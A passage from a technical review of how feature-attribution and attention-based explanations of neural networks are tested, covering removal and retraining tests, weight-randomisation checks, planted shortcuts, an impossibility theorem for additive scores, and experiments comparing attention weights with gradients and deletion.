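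An explanation can do well on one measure and badly on the other. In the photograph where either of two dogs is enough for the label "dog", an explanation that picks one dog has a perfect sufficiency of 0. Its comprehensiveness is also 0, the worst possible result here, because the other dog is still visible.

Huang and Chan found a similar split when they removed words from film reviews in steps of 5% and recorded how often a language model changed its answer. With Llama-3.1-8B, integrated gradients did slightly worse than random scores on deletion (0.169 against 0.177, where higher is better) but clearly better on insertion (0.128 against 0.172, where lower is better). The pattern was the same with Mistral-7B. The two tests therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether integrated gradients does better than random scores.

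### Tests for generated text

To test the scores of sentences in a prompt, Cohen-Wang and colleagues use two measures in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*. One is the top-k drop:

top-k drop = ln p(answer | full prompt) − ln p(answer | prompt without the top k sentences)

If removing the top five sentences lowers the answer's probability from 0.020 to 0.002, the top-5 drop is ln 10, or about 2.3.

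The top-k drop doesn't test any scores outside the top k. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests all of them. An analyst removes many random sets of sentences and, for each set, adds up the scores of the sentences that remain. The LDS is the rank correlation between these sums and the answer's actual probabilities. Suppose sentences A, B and C have scores of 2.0, 1.5 and 0.2:

| Sentences kept | Sum of scores | Probability of the answer |
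| --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | 3.5 | 0.60 |
| A and C | 2.2 | 0.55 |
| B and C | 1.7 | 0.58 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.02 |

The sums put the two middle rows in the wrong order, so the LDS is 0.8 instead of 1. The LDS compares only ranks, so it would still be 0.8 if every score were ten times too large.

### Why removal tests can mislead

A removal test favours attribution methods that remove features the same way the test does, as earlier sections showed for blurred baselines and for substituting likely words. Huang and Chan point out that Value Zeroing is an extreme case, because it scores a token by setting its representation to zero and measuring the effect. In theory, it should therefore rank first in any test that zeroes tokens and measures the change in probability, whatever its other merits.

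The LDS has the same problem, because ContextCite fits a linear model to the effects of random deletions and the LDS measures how well a sum of scores predicts such effects. Cohen-Wang and colleagues openly define influence as the effect of removal, and call a model fitted to enough deletions "an oracle of sorts". The LDS is a reasonable test for someone who wants to know what deleting a sentence would do, but it is weaker evidence about any other sense of "relied on".

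Removing words or parts of an image makes the input unnatural, so useful controls include removing the same number of random words or blanking out background areas of a photograph. Comparing several kinds of removal also helps. If method A beats method B with deleted words but loses with masked words, it is still unclear which method is more faithful.

According to Sarpong and Commey, Tomsett and colleagues found that popular faithfulness measures correlate only weakly with one another, and that the best method on one measure is often the worst on another. A single removal test is therefore weak evidence that a method's scores match the model, especially when the paper reporting the test also proposes the method.

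### Retraining after removal

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) tries to solve the problem of unnatural inputs with a procedure called ROAR (remove and retrain):

1. Use the attribution method to score the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-scoring share of pixels in each image, such as 30%, with an uninformative value.
3. Train a new model on the altered images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
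4. Repeat with other shares, and compare the results with those for randomly chosen pixels.

The new model has seen blanks during training, so a fall in accuracy should come from lost information rather than from unfamiliar blanks. Retraining adds computing time. The paper repeats the training five times for each method and share, so testing four methods at five shares would take 100 training runs.

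*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran ROAR on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. With integrated gradients, Guided Backpropagation and DeepSHAP (a fast approximation of Shapley values), accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels were removed. With Grad-CAM and three other methods, removing the highest-scoring pixels lowered accuracy.

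Neighbouring pixels are nearly redundant, which is why the classifiers that Vandenhirtz and Vogt trained on photographs with most pixels missing did so well. When a grainy map removes scattered pixels, the new model can get the same information from their neighbours, whereas a smooth map removes whole patches. Integrated gradients, which produce grainy maps, can therefore do poorly on this test even if they pick relevant pixels. The CIFAR-10 results fit this explanation, since smoothing the maps of one method made it perform about as well as Grad-CAM. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent "blurriness bias" in ROAR and in a related benchmark called ROAD.

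*GANMEX* (2020) raises a more basic objection, that ROAR evaluates a series of new models, so its results reflect which features are informative in the dataset more than how the model that needs explaining behaves. In the table with the same measurement in two columns, the model f = x_2 uses only x_2, so a faithful attribution gives x_2 all the credit. If the analyst removes x_2 and retrains, the new model uses x_1 and predicts just as well, so the correct attribution fails the test. The ROAR paper acknowledges that accuracy may not fall until every redundant copy is removed.

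The shape of the blanks can also reveal the label. If a method marks exactly the pixels of the bird, every altered bird photograph contains a bird-shaped hole, and the new model can learn to recognise that hole. ROAR therefore tests whether a method finds useful information in a dataset, and is poorly suited to auditing one model.

### Keeping the amount of text equal

Retraining a large language model for every test is impractical. An alternative by Zhao and Shan removes words at random, using the scores as probabilities: a word with a score of 0.8 stays in 80% of the altered texts, and otherwise its vector becomes zero. The test then compares the model's probabilities for the next token before and after, using the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. This gives soft versions of the two measures for text:

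soft sufficiency = 1 − (distance when high-scoring words tend to stay) / (distance when every word is zero)

soft comprehensiveness = (distance when high-scoring words tend to go) / (distance when every word is zero)

If soft sufficiency comes out negative, it counts as 0. Higher is better for both.

In January 2026, Huang and Chan showed that this test has a serious flaw. Methods with higher average scores keep more words, which raises soft sufficiency even when the words are the wrong ones. On film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average and had a soft sufficiency of 0.132, while integrated gradients kept 18 words and had a soft sufficiency of 0.089. The best result, 0.138, came from Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, which kept 62 words.

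Huang and Chan correct this by raising every score to a power α, chosen so that each method keeps the same expected share of words. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 keep half of the words on average. Squaring them gives 0.81, 0.25 and 0.01, which keep 36%. The words' ranking by score stays the same. They repeat the test for shares from 5% to 95% and compute the area under the resulting curve.

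They tested eight attribution methods and random scores on two language models, using five datasets. On corrected soft sufficiency, random scores fell to last place on average for both models, as they should. On corrected soft comprehensiveness, random scores still beat three of the eight methods on one model and two on the other. Grad-ELLM came first on this metric for both models, but its lead on one was only 0.520 to 0.517, and its lead on the other came entirely from a single dataset.

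Most methods beat random scores only when the test kept more than about half of the words. Huang and Chan can't tell whether this is because the models need context to do the task at all, or because the methods rank the most important words in the wrong order. A wrong order would matter a great deal, since users mostly look at the top few words.

The corrected test still feeds the model zero vectors, which no real text contains. It also treats scores as probabilities, so a method that ranks the words perfectly can be rated lower because its scores are on the wrong scale.

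### Scrambling the model

Removal tests measure how well an attribution predicts the effects of removing parts of the input. Randomisation tests make a more basic check of whether the attribution depends on the model at all. If an attribution map barely changes when random numbers replace the model's weights, it can't reflect what the model learned.

The first section described a test by Adebayo and colleagues with a bird photograph. They scrambled the network's weights from the output layer downwards, and also randomised single layers while leaving the others intact. In a second test, they shuffled the labels on images of digits and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. This network has learned nothing general about what a digit looks like, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

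The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed. Guided Backpropagation gave positive scores to most of the digit even for the network with shuffled labels.

After the researchers randomised several layers, the integrated gradients map still showed the outline of the bird, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score was still similar to the original. But the signs were scrambled, so the correlation between the signed scores fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The outline and ranking persisted because integrated gradients multiply each gradient by the pixel's distance from the baseline. If the baseline is black, a pixel with brightness 0.01 needs a gradient 90 times as large to match one with brightness 0.9, so a bright digit on a dark background shows up whatever the gradients are. Anyone who runs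 this test should therefore compare signed scores as well as look at the maps.

*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the tests and found that all methods that leave the gradients unmodified were sensitive to random weights. It also noted that results depend on how the weights are randomised.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argued that the results of these tests depend on the task. When a photograph contains a single object, a map of its edges looks similar to a map of the relevant pixels, for any model. The paper instead used images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one model to recognise the digit and another to recognise the shape. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the correct object for each model, and its maps looked different from those of a random network. Guided Backpropagation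 and the plain gradient both passed, so the paper concludes that these tests give no reason to prefer one over the other.

This doesn't overturn the original result. A map that stays the same when the weights are randomized is useless for debugging that model on that image, even if the same method works on other images. But a published pass or fail isn't a permanent property of a method. The test is easy to run, so it makes sense to run it on the model and data in question. Passing proves little, as Sarpong and Commey also stress, since a method that output new random numbers each time would pass.

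### Planting a shortcut

Researchers can approximate a known correct answer by training a model to rely on a feature they have chosen. Sarpong and Commey describe a version for text in which Bastings and colleagues add a word that predicts the label to the training data, verify that the trained model uses it, and check whether the attribution method ranks it near the top. The verification is necessary because a model may not use the word even though it predicts the label.

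Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, planted shortcuts that are harder to see. In one experiment, they trained a ResNet50 to tell blond from non-blond hair on 4,975 blond women, 4,975 non-blond men, and only 25 images each of blond men and non-blond women. A network can do well on such data by recognising the person's sex. The ResNet50 used this shortcut, as shown by its 21% accuracy in its worst group on test images with balanced groups.

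Their method, OSCAR, compares this model with two others, one trained to recognise hair colour on more balanced data and one trained to recognise sex:

1. Compute a Grad-CAM map for every test image and each model.
2. Divide the images into the same regions, average the map within each region, and rank the regions.
3. Take each region's median rank over all images. This gives one list of ranks per model.
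4. Remove from the skewed model's list and the sex model's list whatever the balanced model's list predicts, using linear regression.
5. Correlate what is left.

A region raises the correlation if, for example, it ranks much higher for both the skewed model and the sex model than its rank for the balanced model would predict. The correlations were 0.85 to 0.97 for the faces, 0.89 for brain scans, and 0.76 to 0.92 for chest X-rays, where the planted link was between sex and fluid around the lungs. Grids and superpixels gave similar results. When the researchers added more counterexamples to the training data, the correlation fell towards zero for the X-rays and became negative for the faces, which is consistent with it measuring reliance on the shortcut.

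A common alternative is to train a simple classifier to predict a person's sex from the network's internal features. This would have missed the difference, because a network can contain information without using it. The classifier worked almost equally well for the skewed and the balanced hair-colour models (AUROCs of 0.98 and 0.97 with ResNet50), even though only the skewed one had such a poor worst group.

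The best evidence that the regions matter comes from an intervention in which Achara and colleagues weakened the network's features in regions linked to the shortcut and strengthened those in regions linked to the task. Accuracy in the worst group rose from 21% to 75%, but stayed at 21% on average when the region map was randomly displaced. With a different network, accuracy in that group rose only from 17% to 38%. On the X-rays, the intervention helped one network slightly and made the other slightly worse.

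OSCAR is mainly a test of models, and it assumes the attribution maps are accurate. It works as a test of the maps only because the researchers knew which models had the shortcut. Even then, nobody knows exactly which pixels reveal a person's sex, so OSCAR can't confirm locations as precisely as a test with a planted watermark could. It also needs images that line up, such as cropped faces, because a region must show roughly the same thing in every image. And it would miss a shortcut that the model uses in only a small part of the dataset.

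A test that plants a shortcut in a model should also include a control model without the shortcut. In the watermark experiments described at the start, the attribution methods would have appeared to succeed if the researchers had tested only the models with the shortcut.

### A limit on additive scores

Certain scores can't be used to answer some questions about a model, however accurately they are computed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* for methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. Shapley values and integrated gradients have both properties.

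The theorem concerns small changes to one feature. Take an input, a feature and a small range around the feature's value, and let A and B be two different ways in which the output could depend on the feature within that range. For instance, A could be "rises" and B "falls". A user sees the scores and has to decide between A and B. Call the user's lowest chance of being right over all models that behave like A the specificity, and the lowest chance over all models that behave like B the sensitivity. Then, for any rule the user might follow,

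specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin flip also achieves 1. The theorem requires the class of models to include simple piecewise linear functions, which ordinary neural networks can represent. It also requires the baseline to lie at least partly outside the small range.

For example, if a model f has one feature, with baseline 0 and input 1, completeness requires the feature's score to be f(1) − f(0).

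| Model | f(0) | f(0.5) | f(1) | Score | Just around x = 1, the output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A straight line | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | rises |
| Up, then down | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | falls |
| Down, then up | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | rises |

The first two models have the same score but behave in opposite ways near the input. The last one has a score of 0, although it behaves exactly like the straight line from 0.5 upwards. A positive score therefore doesn't mean that raising the feature raises the output, and a score of zero doesn't mean that the model ignores the feature.

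The theorem is about the worst case, and trained networks may be better behaved than these zigzags, so Bilodeau and colleagues add a calculation and an experiment. They calculate that for a simple family of random polynomials, the sign of the score gives the wrong direction between a quarter and half of the time. In the experiment, they trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, varied single features by up to 10% of their range, and checked whether the scores predicted the direction and size of the effect. Shapley values and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets. Every method was close to guessing on the images, but the features there were single pixels, which are poor features, so this result is weak evidence about scores for regions.

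The theorem leaves a good deal standing:

- The scores still correctly divide up the total change from the baseline. The mistake is to read them as predictions about small changes.
- For linear models, all the common methods recover the model's behaviour.
- For sufficiently small changes, the plain gradient is reliable.
- Anyone can change the feature and rerun the model. Suppose the output never changes faster than the feature does, and the user wants to know whether a change of up to 0.05 in one feature can move the output by 0.01. By a formula in the paper, five random trials detect this with a probability of 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%, and never raise a false alarm. The cost grows quickly with the number of features that change together, to roughly 20,000 runs for ten.

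*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of collinear features can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

### An order of tests

It makes sense to start with the tests that take the least compute, because a failure there makes the more compute-intensive ones unnecessary. This list omits agreement with another attribution method because two methods can share the same error.

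1. **Ask whether the question needs an attribution.** If it concerns a few known features, change them and rerun the model. An attribution fails here if it gives a feature a score near zero and changing that feature clearly moves the output.
2. **Repeat the attribution** with another random seed and with slight changes to the input. Failure means that the top features change while the prediction stays the same. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, offer an index for this kind of stability, which they see as a complement to tests of faithfulness. An edge detector is perfectly stable too.
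3. **Randomise the weights**, starting at the output layer. The method fails if the signed scores still correlate strongly with the originals.
4. **Remove the top features**, and separately keep only those. Use at least two replacement values, the same number of features for every method, and a random ranking for comparison. For images, add an edge detector. Failure is a curve no better than the random one, or a result that reverses with the replacement value.
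5. **Plant a shortcut** that resembles the problem the attribution is supposed to find, and train a second model without it. There are two ways to fail: the shortcut drives the predictions but ranks low, or it ranks just as high for the model that never learned it.
6. **Remove and retrain** only if the aim is to learn which features are informative in the data. A method fails if accuracy falls no faster than it does with random removal, but redundant features can cause the same result.

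## Comparing attention weights with what words do to the prediction

Between 2019 and 2022, researchers tested whether words with large attention weights also matter to the prediction. They mostly studied small text classifiers with a recurrent encoder and a single attention layer, a design that transformers have since largely replaced. Their numerical results are therefore partly of historical interest, but the arithmetic behind them applies to any attention layer.

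### A weight is not a contribution

In these classifiers, each token adds its attention weight a_i times its push p_i (θ·h_i in the first section) to the output. Suppose a text has three words and the classifier predicts "positive" when the output is above zero:

| | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attention weight | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Push | 0.1 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| Contribution (weight × push) | 0.07 | 0.40 | −0.10 |
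| Output without this word | 1.00 | −0.04 | 0.52 |

The contributions add up to an output of 0.37. To remove a word, the analyst sets its weight to 0 and rescales the other weights so they sum to 1. Without word 1, the weights are 2/3 and 1/3, so the output is 1.33 − 0.33 = 1.0. Without word 2, the output is about −0.04 and the prediction changes to "negative".

Word 1 has by far the largest weight and the smallest contribution. Removing it also raises the output, even though its contribution is positive. This happens because the output is a weighted average of the pushes, and a word that pushes less than the average holds the average down. If S is the output, removing word i lowers it by

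a_i (p_i − S) / (1 − a_i)

The weight affects the size of this change, but whether the output rises or falls depends only on how the word's push compares with the average. In this example the weights rank the words correctly by the size of the change (0.63, 0.41 and 0.15), but a reader who took the darkest shading as support for "positive" would still be wrong about word 1.

The formula covers only the attention layer. The encoder mixes neighbouring words into each vector, so deleting word 1 from the text would also change the vectors of the other words, and could have a different effect from setting word 1's weight to zero. Some of the experiments below delete words, while others set weights to zero.

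### Agreement with gradients and with deletion

Jain and Wallace compared attention weights with two other scores for words. The first is the absolute value of the gradient times the input. The second, leave-one-out, is how much the output probabilities change, in either direction, when a word is removed. Neither score is ever negative, so a poor match with attention could not be due merely to attention weights having no sign.

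The tasks included classifying film reviews, news articles, tweets about drug side effects and hospital notes, answering questions about a text, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Average text length ranged from 8 to about 2,200 words across the datasets. The main model used a BiLSTM, a type of recurrent encoder. A comparison model used an "averaging" encoder that processes each word separately, so its vectors contain no information about neighbouring words.

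They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.44 means 72% of pairs are in the same order. The ranges in the table cover the averages for the different labels.

| Data | Attention and gradient, BiLSTM | Attention and leave-one-out, BiLSTM | Attention and gradient, averaging encoder |
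| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.43–0.44 | 0.34 | 0.67–0.68 |
| Posts about hockey or baseball | 0.07–0.21 | 0.06–0.20 | 0.75–0.79 |
| Diabetes in hospital notes | 0.40–0.42 | 0.41–0.45 | 0.75 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 0.31–0.33 | 0.16–0.36 | 0.57–0.59 |
| Questions that require two facts (bAbI) | −0.02 | −0.01 | 0.68 |

Across the datasets, agreement between attention and gradients ranged from −0.02 to 0.49 for the BiLSTM and from 0.50 to 0.79 for the averaging encoder. With the BiLSTM, gradients and leave-one-out agreed with each other more than either agreed with attention, by 0.20 to 0.25 on average.

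The large difference between the encoders suggests that much of the disagreement comes from mixing words together. However, some of the averaging encoder's agreement arises because Jain and Wallace held the attention weights constant when they computed gradients. If a word affects the output only through its own vector, its gradient is then its attention weight times another factor, so the two are bound to be correlated. In a BiLSTM, a word also affects its neighbours' vectors, so its gradient includes their attention weights too.

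Jain and Wallace acknowledge that gradients and leave-one-out are not the truth about a model, and that nobody can say how high τ should be. They still think that poor agreement with several such measures should worry people who use attention as an explanation. (They also shuffled the weights and searched for very different ones that gave the same prediction, which the next section covers.)

### Other methods disagree too

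One could reply that low agreement proves little if established methods also disagree with one another. In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) tested whether they do, using LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT (which compares the network's activations with those for a baseline input) and two approximations of Shapley values. They used five datasets and two models, a BiLSTM like Jain and Wallace's and the small transformer DistilBERT. For DistilBERT, they combined the attention weights of all layers into one score per token.

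On DistilBERT, the other methods had an average τ of only 0.11 with one another and 0.17 with attention, so dismissing attention for low agreement would mean dismissing every other method as well. The reply is weaker for the BiLSTM, the kind of model that Jain and Wallace mostly studied, because there the other methods agreed with one another at 0.43 and with attention at 0.18.

The results also differ between tasks, which these averages don't show. The table gives the range of τ over pairs of methods, excluding pairs in which one method is an approximation built on the other.

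| Model and data | Attention with the other methods | The other methods with one another |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BiLSTM, film reviews (IMDB) | 0.20–0.25 | 0.56–0.74 |
| BiLSTM, sentence pairs (SNLI) | 0.22–0.32 | 0.16–0.27 |
| DistilBERT, film reviews (IMDB) | 0.13–0.25 | 0.07–0.14 |
| DistilBERT, sentence pairs (SNLI) | 0.14–0.22 | 0.06–0.15 |

The first row is the only one where attention agreed less with the other methods than they agreed with one another. For the sentence pairs, the two levels of agreement were about the same, even on the BiLSTM.

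Kendall's τ also poorly reflects how people use these scores. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten et al., 2022) shows six heat maps for the sentence "technically, the film is about as interesting as an insurance commercial". The maps highlight roughly the same words, and nearly all of them mark "technically", yet the average τ between them is 0.01. τ weights the order of "the" and "is" as heavily as the order of "interesting" and "an". If two methods agreed perfectly on the top three words of a 20-word sentence and ranked the other 17 at random, their τ would average only 0.28, because 136 of the 190 word pairs contain none of the top three.

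Neely and colleagues (2022) seem right to conclude that researchers should stop judging explanations by rank correlation. They recommend checking instead whether explanations match human intuition for the task, possibly together with other tests. That advice is less convincing, because comparing explanations with intuition tests their plausibility rather than their faithfulness.

### Removing the highest weights until the decision changes

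Another way to test attention is to look at the model's decision rather than compare attention with other scores. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set selected attention weights to zero, rescaled the others and reran the rest of the classifier, as in the three-word example. They left the encoder's vectors unchanged, so they tested only whether attention identifies the vectors that matter to the layers after attention. This is an easier test for attention to pass than whether it identifies the important words.

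Their models predicted the topic of questions on Yahoo Answers and the ratings of film, product and business reviews. Some models had one attention layer over all the words. Others combined the words of each sentence into a vector and then applied attention to the sentences. For these models, the researchers tested only the attention weights on sentences.

They began by removing a single sentence, either the one with the highest weight or a random one. In 84 to 90% of documents, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the decision. In roughly 8 to 12%, the decision changed only when the top sentence was removed, and in about 1 to 3%, only when the random one was. Removing the top sentence also nearly always changed the output probabilities more than removing the random one. In the few exceptions, the two sentences tended to have similar weights.

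This result moderately supports using attention weights to judge what affects the prediction. The many unchanged decisions are weak evidence against it, because a document can contain several sentences that would each be enough for the same decision, like the photograph with two dogs. The stronger evidence against it is that removing the item with the top weight often had almost the same effect on the output as removing the random one, even when the top weight was 0.4 higher.

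Serrano and Smith then removed items one after another, from the top of a ranking downwards, until the decision changed. A ranking that finds a smaller set does a better job of identifying what the decision depends on. They compared four rankings:

- the attention weights
- the gradient of the predicted label's probability with respect to each attention weight
- the product of the weight and this gradient
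- a random order

In the three-word example, removing words in order of attention starts with word 1, which raises the output to 1.0. Removing word 2 next leaves only word 3 and an output of −1.0, so the decision changes after two removals. The gradient with respect to a word's weight is proportional to that word's push, so both gradient-based rankings put word 2 first, and removing it alone changes the decision.

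Sixteen of the models had an encoder that mixed neighbouring words or sentences. For ten of these, the gradient ranking needed a smaller set than attention to change the decision in more than half of the test documents. For all sixteen, the gradient ranking beat attention at least 1.6 times as often as attention beat it. Ranking by the product often did slightly better still. Attention still usually beat the random order.

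The gradient rankings have some advantage in this test, since a gradient with respect to the attention weights estimates what happens when those weights change. They also account for direction, so words that oppose the prediction come last in the order of removal, while ranking by attention may put them early. These are also reasons to prefer gradient rankings, at least for someone who wants to know what supports a decision.

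The encoder made a large difference here too. With a recurrent encoder and attention over words, the researchers often had to remove a large share of the words before the decision changed, sometimes nearly all of them. They needed to remove far fewer with a convolutional encoder, which combines each word with only the two nearest words on each side. Without an encoder, the number fell further, and attention did about as well as the gradient ranking or better. Serrano and Smith think that recurrent encoders spread the evidence from a few informative words over many vectors. If so, a heat map with five dark words is misleading, because the vectors of the pale words contain the same evidence.

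### When a highlighted word opposes the prediction

A word can have a large effect and still count against the prediction, as word 1 did. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, check for this directly:

1. Find the feature with the largest score, ignoring its sign.
2. Remove it and record ΔC, the original probability of the predicted label minus the new one.
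3. Count a violation if the score and ΔC have opposite signs.

Attention weights are never negative, so for attention there is a violation whenever removing the top feature raises the model's confidence. This happens in the three-word example. Scoring the words by attention times gradient ranks word 2 highest, with a positive score, and removing word 2 lowers the output, so there is no violation.

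Liu and colleagues applied the test to nine attribution methods on nine datasets, including two that contain questions about images. They averaged the results over three kinds of removal: deleting the feature, setting its attention weight to zero, and replacing it with a mask token. Most methods had violations. Raw attention and other methods whose scores have no sign did worst. Multiplying attention by its gradient greatly reduced the number of violations.

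They also found that established measures such as comprehensiveness and sufficiency did not detect these violations. In one model that answers questions about images, there were many cases where attention ranked the image regions well by the size of their effect, yet removing the top 10% of regions made the model more confident in its answer.

The test covers only the top feature, and a rise of 0.001 counts the same as a rise of 0.5, so some violations may be noise from the removal. Readers of a heat map normally take a highlighted word as a reason for the prediction, and the test shows that this reading is unreliable, even if attention weights were never meant to show direction.

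### Attention, gradients and LIME as formulas

*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) proves how attention weights relate to gradients and to LIME in a simplified transformer. The model has one layer with several attention heads, and its output is a linear function of the weighted averages the heads compute.

With a single head, their formula for the gradient leads to a simple expression for a word's gradient times its input vector:

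gradient × input = a_i [p_i + e_i (p_i − S)]

Here e_i is the score that the softmax turns into the attention weight. The expression has two parts because changing a word's vector changes both how strongly the word pushes and how much weight it receives. The difference p_i − S, which compares the word's push with the average, also determined the effect of removing a word. In the three-word example, scores of 1.95, 0.69 and 0 produce the weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and gradient times input is −0.30, 0.63 and −0.10. It is negative for the word with the largest weight, which agrees with the effect of removing that word.

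For LIME, with an "unknown word" token in place of each removed word, they show that a word's score is approximately

1.5 (a_i p_i − a′_i p′_i)

where a′_i and p′_i are the weight and push of the unknown-word token in the same position. So LIME measures the word's contribution relative to that of its replacement, and a different replacement token would give different scores. The average S does not appear because the proof assumes that the text fills only a small part of a long input window. The rest is padding, which also receives attention, so removing a word hardly affects the other weights. In a text of three words without padding, the approximation would not hold.

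Both formulas contain a_i, which explains why attention is often correlated with the other scores. They also contain p_i, which attention leaves out.

In one review from the paper, all the methods gave the word "questionable" a high score, but only LIME and gradient times input marked it as negative. Unlike every other method, the attention weights ranked "popular" highest, whether combined across heads by average or by maximum.

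Lopardo and colleagues conclude that gradients and LIME provide more insight than attention weights, though they acknowledge that both methods have flaws. Their proofs cover one layer without the nonlinear functions that usually follow attention, so they don't show how large the differences are in a deep transformer. Still, it would be surprising if adding more layers after the attention weights made those weights a better summary of the output.

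### An attempt to make attention more faithful

If much of the trouble comes from mixing words together, a model could be designed to keep more information about each word separate. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, do this by giving each word in the vocabulary a score that doesn't depend on its context. The classifier multiplies each term of the weighted sum by this score:

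c = Σ_i a_i s_i h_i

In the simplest version, the model learns one number for each word in the vocabulary, multiplies the word's input vector by that number and sums the entries to get s_i. "Terrible" therefore has the same s_i in every review, while a_i and h_i still depend on the surrounding text.

They trained classifiers with and without these scores on five datasets, using five encoders and two common forms of attention. Accuracy stayed about the same. To test the explanations, they deleted words from the text in order of importance. The table shows averages for the simplest version, with a range covering the two forms of attention.

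| Ranking of the words | Decisions changed by deleting the top word, without → with the new scores | Share of words deleted before the decision changed, without → with the new scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attention | 5.4–8.4% → 4.3–7.3% | 44–60% → 39–52% |
| Attention × gradient | 8.2–11.7% → 11.8–14.0% | 32–41% → 17–21% |

Attention times gradient improved a lot. On a set of long hospital notes, deleting words in the order it ranked them changed the decision after about 44 words instead of 220. The plain attention weights improved only slightly on one measure and got worse on the other. This makes sense because much of the information about a word's importance has moved into s_i, which the attention weight leaves out but the gradient with respect to a_i includes.

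Chrysostomou and Aletras also report that their best ranking needed fewer deletions than leave-one-out, gradient times input and integrated gradients in 40 of 50 comparisons. But they computed the other methods' scores on models without the new component. Decisions that depend on fewer words take fewer deletions to change, whatever the ranking, and the other methods also usually needed fewer deletions on the new models. The result is therefore better evidence that the new component makes classifiers easier to explain than that attention is the best way to explain them. Like other repairs that require retraining, the component doesn't suit an audit.

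### Input-scoring methods or attention?

In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova ask why anyone should try to make attention a better explanation when other methods already score the input. They point out that papers on attention rarely say who the explanation is for. The implied user is usually a developer who wants to know which input words mattered most to a prediction and cares more about faithfulness than plausibility.

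For that purpose, they recommend methods such as gradient times input, integrated gradients or deleting words. These cover the whole computation from the words to the output, whereas an attention weight describes one step in the middle, after the encoder has mixed information from different words and before later layers have used the result. They also find it ironic to judge attention by its agreement with gradients, because if gradients are good enough to be the standard, the developer could simply use them.

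Reading attention weights takes no computation beyond the prediction itself, which is a practical advantage. Bastings and Filippova reply that a gradient takes one line of code and one backward pass, which is still very fast. An analyst who can read the attention weights usually has the access needed to compute gradients too. Bastings and Filippova's argument doesn't depend on any particular input-scoring method being reliable. They acknowledge that deleting words creates unnatural texts, that some gradient methods give strange results, and that a list of scores for single words can only partly explain a deep network.

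They also allow that attention may be useful in research on how models work, for example on what individual attention heads do. An explanation can also be useful to people whether or not it is faithful. In a study they cite, people finished a task faster with the help of attention weights that had been trained with human guidance.

The experiments support using attention as a rough guide to where to look. In Serrano and Smith's tests, the sentence with the highest weight usually mattered more than a random one, and attention did well when the vectors contained little context. Someone with a million documents might use the weights to choose passages for closer reading, since even one backward pass per document would take a lot of compute. Before reporting that a word influenced a prediction, they should delete it and run the model again. If gradients are available, multiplying each weight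 by its gradient gives a better first guess than the weight alone and also indicates whether the word supports or opposes the prediction.

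## Changing the attention weights and watching the prediction

Jain and Wallace's second argument against attention as an explanation doesn't require comparing it with another scoring method. They argue that if a model would have made the same prediction with very different attention weights, the weights it used can't be the explanation. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) sums up their position as two requirements: attention must agree with other measures of importance, and it must be exclusive, meaning that very different weights would not give the same prediction.

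In a film review containing "what a waste of time", the classifier put much of its attention on "waste". Jain and Wallace kept the word vectors the same but moved the weight to other words, mainly "was", and the predicted probability of a positive review stayed at 0.01. Someone who saw only the new weights would conclude that "was" made the classifier rate the review as negative.

### Shuffled weights and distant weights

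To compare two predictions, Jain and Wallace use the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the label probabilities. With two labels, this equals the change in either probability, so a move from 0.01 to 0.03 is a distance of 0.02. To compare two sets of weights a and b, they use the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(a, b) = ½ Σ_i a_i ln(a_i/m_i) + ½ Σ_i b_i ln(b_i/m_i)

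where m_i is the average of a_i and b_i. It is 0 for identical weights and reaches its maximum, ln 2 or 0.693, when the two sets have no words in common. If three words have the weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, swapping the largest and the smallest gives a divergence of 0.25.

In the first experiment, they shuffled each text's attention weights 100 times, left the encoder's vectors unchanged, and recorded the median change in the prediction. For the film review, it was 0.006. Many other predictions also barely changed, even when one word had a large share of the attention.

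In the second experiment, they searched for the attention weights that differed most from the originals while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). For many texts, the search found weights whose divergence from the originals was close to the maximum. Such weights were only slightly harder to find when the original weights were concentrated on a few words.

The main exception was hospital notes of patients with diabetes. Shuffling the attention weights changed the predictions for these notes a lot, and the search found only weights similar to the originals. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few words in these notes indicate diabetes with near certainty.

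### Why other weights are easy to find

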